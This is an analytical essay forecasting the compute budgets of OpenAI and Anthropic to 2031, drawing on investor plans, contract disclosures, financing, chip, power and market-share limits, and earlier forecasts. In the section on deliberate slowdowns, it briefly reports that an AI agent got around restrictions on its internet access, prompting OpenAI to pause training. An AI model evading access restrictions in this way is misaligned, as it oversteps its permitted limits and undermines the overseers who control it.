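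OpenAI's plans run to 2030. The company gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in a July presentation seen by the *Financial Times*, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects its revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

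If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and OpenAI's spending grows at a steady rate from the $50 billion planned for 2026, it has to grow about 65% a year and would reach about $370 billion in 2030. That is slightly more than OpenAI's forecast revenue for that year, so the actual plan probably has faster growth at first and slower growth later. Even OpenAI, which has good reason to show investors an ambitious plan, doesn't expect its budget to keep tripling.

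### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Contracts are better evidence than plans because breaking them costs money. But reported totals for Anthropic's contracts range from about $800 billion to $901 billion, and an earlier report gave $518 billion. The totals differ mostly because Anthropic left the figure blank in the first public version of its prospectus.

| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
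|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, 29 September, from a confidential draft | Spending with six partners over a decade |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the filing of 26 October | Its own sum of the deals that Anthropic named |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (CNA) carries the Reuters report. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK) explains that MarketWatch combined deals with different terms to reach its figure of up to $807 billion.

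The sum by Tom's Hardware includes two items that Anthropic's own total leaves out because they have no fixed price: $125–150 billion for Google chips due between 2028 and 2031, and about $20 billion for AMD hardware. Mint estimates that deals without fixed amounts would add another $150–175 billion to Anthropic's total. Without the two items, the named deals in the Tom's Hardware sum come to $637 billion, which is $258 billion less than the first official total. The difference must therefore come from deals that Anthropic hadn't described, or had signed or enlarged since.

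About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments is also subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March 2027. But it has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum amounts whether or not it uses the chips.

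For a forecast to 2031, the timing of Anthropic's compute commitments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves $381 billion for the three and a quarter years from October 2027 to the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year, nearly three times Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. The remaining $449 billion is spread over the 15 years from 2031 to 2045, an average of $30 billion a year, so the contracts set a fairly high minimum for compute spending in 2030 and a much lower one for 2031.

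Anthropic may well expect to spend more than this. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. If that is still the policy, the contracts are closer to a pessimistic forecast than to a central one.

### Whether investors will keep paying

Developers pay for chips years before they know how much revenue those chips will bring in. They need investors or lenders to cover the gap, which grows with the budget. Between 2026 and 2030, OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and is on course to exhaust that by 2028.

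The strongest evidence that money won't run out soon is how Anthropic has financed its hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Anthropic didn't borrow most of this money directly. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the chips if the payments stop.

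Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last, so the difference in rates overstates what Broadcom's promise is worth. But some investors were evidently willing to take the risk on Anthropic without a guarantee.

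Public investors were willing too. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion in November, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that its shares rose on their first day although the main American indexes fell by more than 2%. The company received about $79.4 billion, since existing shareholders sold some of the shares. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September. That sum and the IPO proceeds together equal half of what it has agreed to spend by the end of 2030, excluding any future revenue.

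The guarantees are weakened, though, by the fact that the guarantors sell the hardware. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as it had to cover Anthropic's leases. Its maximum exposure is $29 billion on the first deal and could reach about $43 billion on a second deal Anthropic announced in October. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warns in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. The chips are also imperfect collateral, because fewer customers can use TPUs than Nvidia's chips.

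Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which is reasonable for 2026. But loans of $50 billion are little evidence that companies could fund budgets of $500 billion a year, which would require enormous revenue.

### Chips and memory

Chip production limits how much computing power developers can buy. A new chip factory takes years to build. Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor), and three companies make almost all of it. If developers order more than these factories can produce, part of the extra spending goes into higher prices.

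The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. That rise and Anthropic's expensive short contracts in the third quarter are both signs of a chip shortage.

There is also evidence that supply is catching up. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory, raised $26.5 billion from investors in July 2026, so it has money to expand. Around the start of December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. This could mean that factories have caught up with demand, in which case chip supply will limit budgets less than it did. It could also mean that customers have started to want less computing, which would make the next round of financing harder.

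Better chips also ease the limit. The computing a dollar buys has historically grown about 30% a year, so a developer with a constant budget could buy almost four times as much after five years.

### Power

A data centre needs a grid connection as well as chips, and getting connected can take longer than constructing the building. At current costs, the $9.7 trillion budget from the simple extrapolation would pay for about 1,100 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, more than twice average US electricity demand. A $400 billion budget would pay for about 47 gigawatts, still far more than the 5 or 6 that outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have at the end of 2026.

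In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Residents may object if they think the new demand raises their bills. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, but hasn't settled how this applies to existing data centres it leases.

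Developers have found several ways around slow grid connections. Anthropic's buildout spreads 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity across five sites from different companies, so one delayed connection doesn't hold up the rest. Developers can also generate their own power. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report, which Reuters couldn't verify, of a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators.

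The price of electricity is unlikely to stop developers. Even if electricity made up all of a data centre's running costs and its price doubled, the total yearly cost would rise by only about a tenth. Power is therefore more likely to delay growth than to end it, at least until developers want hundreds of gigawatts.

### When most of the chips are already theirs

The larger the share of the world's AI compute OpenAI and Anthropic already use, the sooner their growth must slow to match the world's. They probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

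Available compute runs out sooner if other developers grow as well. If the five largest together had 45% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of less than half, and each grew a third faster than the world's total, they would be using all of it by late 2028.

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, and took most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. With no room left, the industry would have to more than double that spending every year to keep frontier compute growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

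The ceiling can rise, because frontier developers' orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. Developers can also rent compute from one another, as Anthropic did with all of xAI's first Colossus data centre. This lets a leading developer keep growing for a while by taking capacity from a weaker one, but it doesn't increase the group's total compute.

This limit has the clearest date. Funding could run short next year or last for a decade, but growth well above the industry's rate can't last much beyond 2030 on any plausible estimate of today's shares. Developers could still train better models with the computing they had, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop.

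### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also choose to slow down, and in 2026 two of them briefly did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning in August, and a hold on the company's largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

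By November, both companies were releasing top models again, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's release suggests it had lifted at least some of its restrictions, though it could have finished training the model before the pause.

Amodei has called for a longer slowdown. In an essay on 12 September, he argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he promised that it would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise included no limit on speed or schedule that an outsider could check.

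Slower development doesn't necessarily reduce a company's compute budget. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra for a week in August, its researchers moved most of the affected computing to experiments with other models. Anthropic has the same incentive to keep its chips in use, on a larger scale, because it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments even if the chips are idle. A company with such contracts would probably use the chips for safety research, smaller models or serving more customers. Anthropic's disclosed commitments rose by $5.5 billion between its two November amendments, two months after Amodei's essay.

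A long pause could still reduce budgets by limiting revenue, because customers would have no better models to pay for. If budgets stayed flat for one year instead of growing by 60%, the budget in 2031 would be 38% smaller. If they stayed flat for two years, it would be 61% smaller. A court could also impose a slowdown. In November 2026, non-profit groups in California asked for an order to stop five groups of developers from building or releasing more capable systems.

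### What the surveys cover

The best-known surveys mostly cover AI capabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about budgets. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. As of July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, using a different definition, expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

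The gap matters because budgets can keep doubling only if AI takes over a great deal of paid work. If the institute's experts are right, revenue will probably fall behind the fastest extrapolations well before 2031. A budget of more than $1 trillion in 2031 looks more plausible if the Metaculus date is right.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated in April 2026 that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. It has also proposed a model that connects AI companies' revenue to the automation of coding and research, as You and Bye mention.

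None of these forecasts covers team sizes or the influence of individual researchers, so there is no comparable expert forecast for testing Christiano's claims about them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI spending have a short track record, but one can soon be checked. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The estimate covers hardware and energy, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life. If that trend continues, the largest run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027.

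GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train, and growth of 2.4-fold a year from its release in March 2023 would bring the cost to $1.1 billion by January 2027. The trend held up well for the first two years. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, so it would have cost roughly $240 million if computing became 30% more cost-effective each year, compared with the about $215 million that the trend implied for its release date.

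The evidence for later models is only indirect. If OpenAI used a tenth of its planned 2026 compute for three months, the cost would be $1.25 billion. OpenAI could therefore easily have paid for a billion-dollar run, though the $1.25 billion includes the cloud companies' profit, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. The projection has probably come true or soon will, but developers no longer disclose what their runs cost, so nobody may be able to confirm it.

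OpenAI has forecast its own finances poorly. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reproduces three of the company's cash burn forecasts, and The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) provides a fourth.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Cash used in 2026 | Cash used in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion |
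| Third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion |
| Late 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion |

The company's estimate of its 2026 cash use rose more than fivefold in under two years. The figures come from press reports, and they don't measure compute directly because cash use also depends on revenue. Still, the company was so wrong about the following year that its forecasts for 2030 are probably unreliable. Its latest forecast for 2027 is the first in the series to go down.

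### A range for 2031

For the developer with the largest compute budget, a reasonable range for 2031 is $100 billion to $1.3 trillion, in 2026 dollars.

The low end assumes that investors or customers lose patience around 2028 and that developers then sign few new contracts. Anthropic's existing commitments would keep its spending near $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Some of those contracts would then expire, and Anthropic would replace only part of the capacity. Its 2031 budget would still be two and a half times its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026.

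At the high end, the budget doubles every year from $40 billion. One company would then be spending about 1% of today's world output on computing, and at current costs it would need about 150 gigawatts of power. AI companies would have to earn trillions of dollars a year, chip makers would have to expand much faster than they plan to, and governments would have to allow it. Continued tripling would require even more, so the range excludes it.

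The middle of the range is more likely than either end. Extending OpenAI's plan by a year, assuming steady growth, gives about $600 billion, while slower growth towards the end of the decade would bring it closer to $400 billion. Anthropic would need about $250 billion a year to reach the tenfold threshold in the forecast question about its accounts. It would probably get there if its financing holds until 2029, but probably not if the financing fails in 2027.
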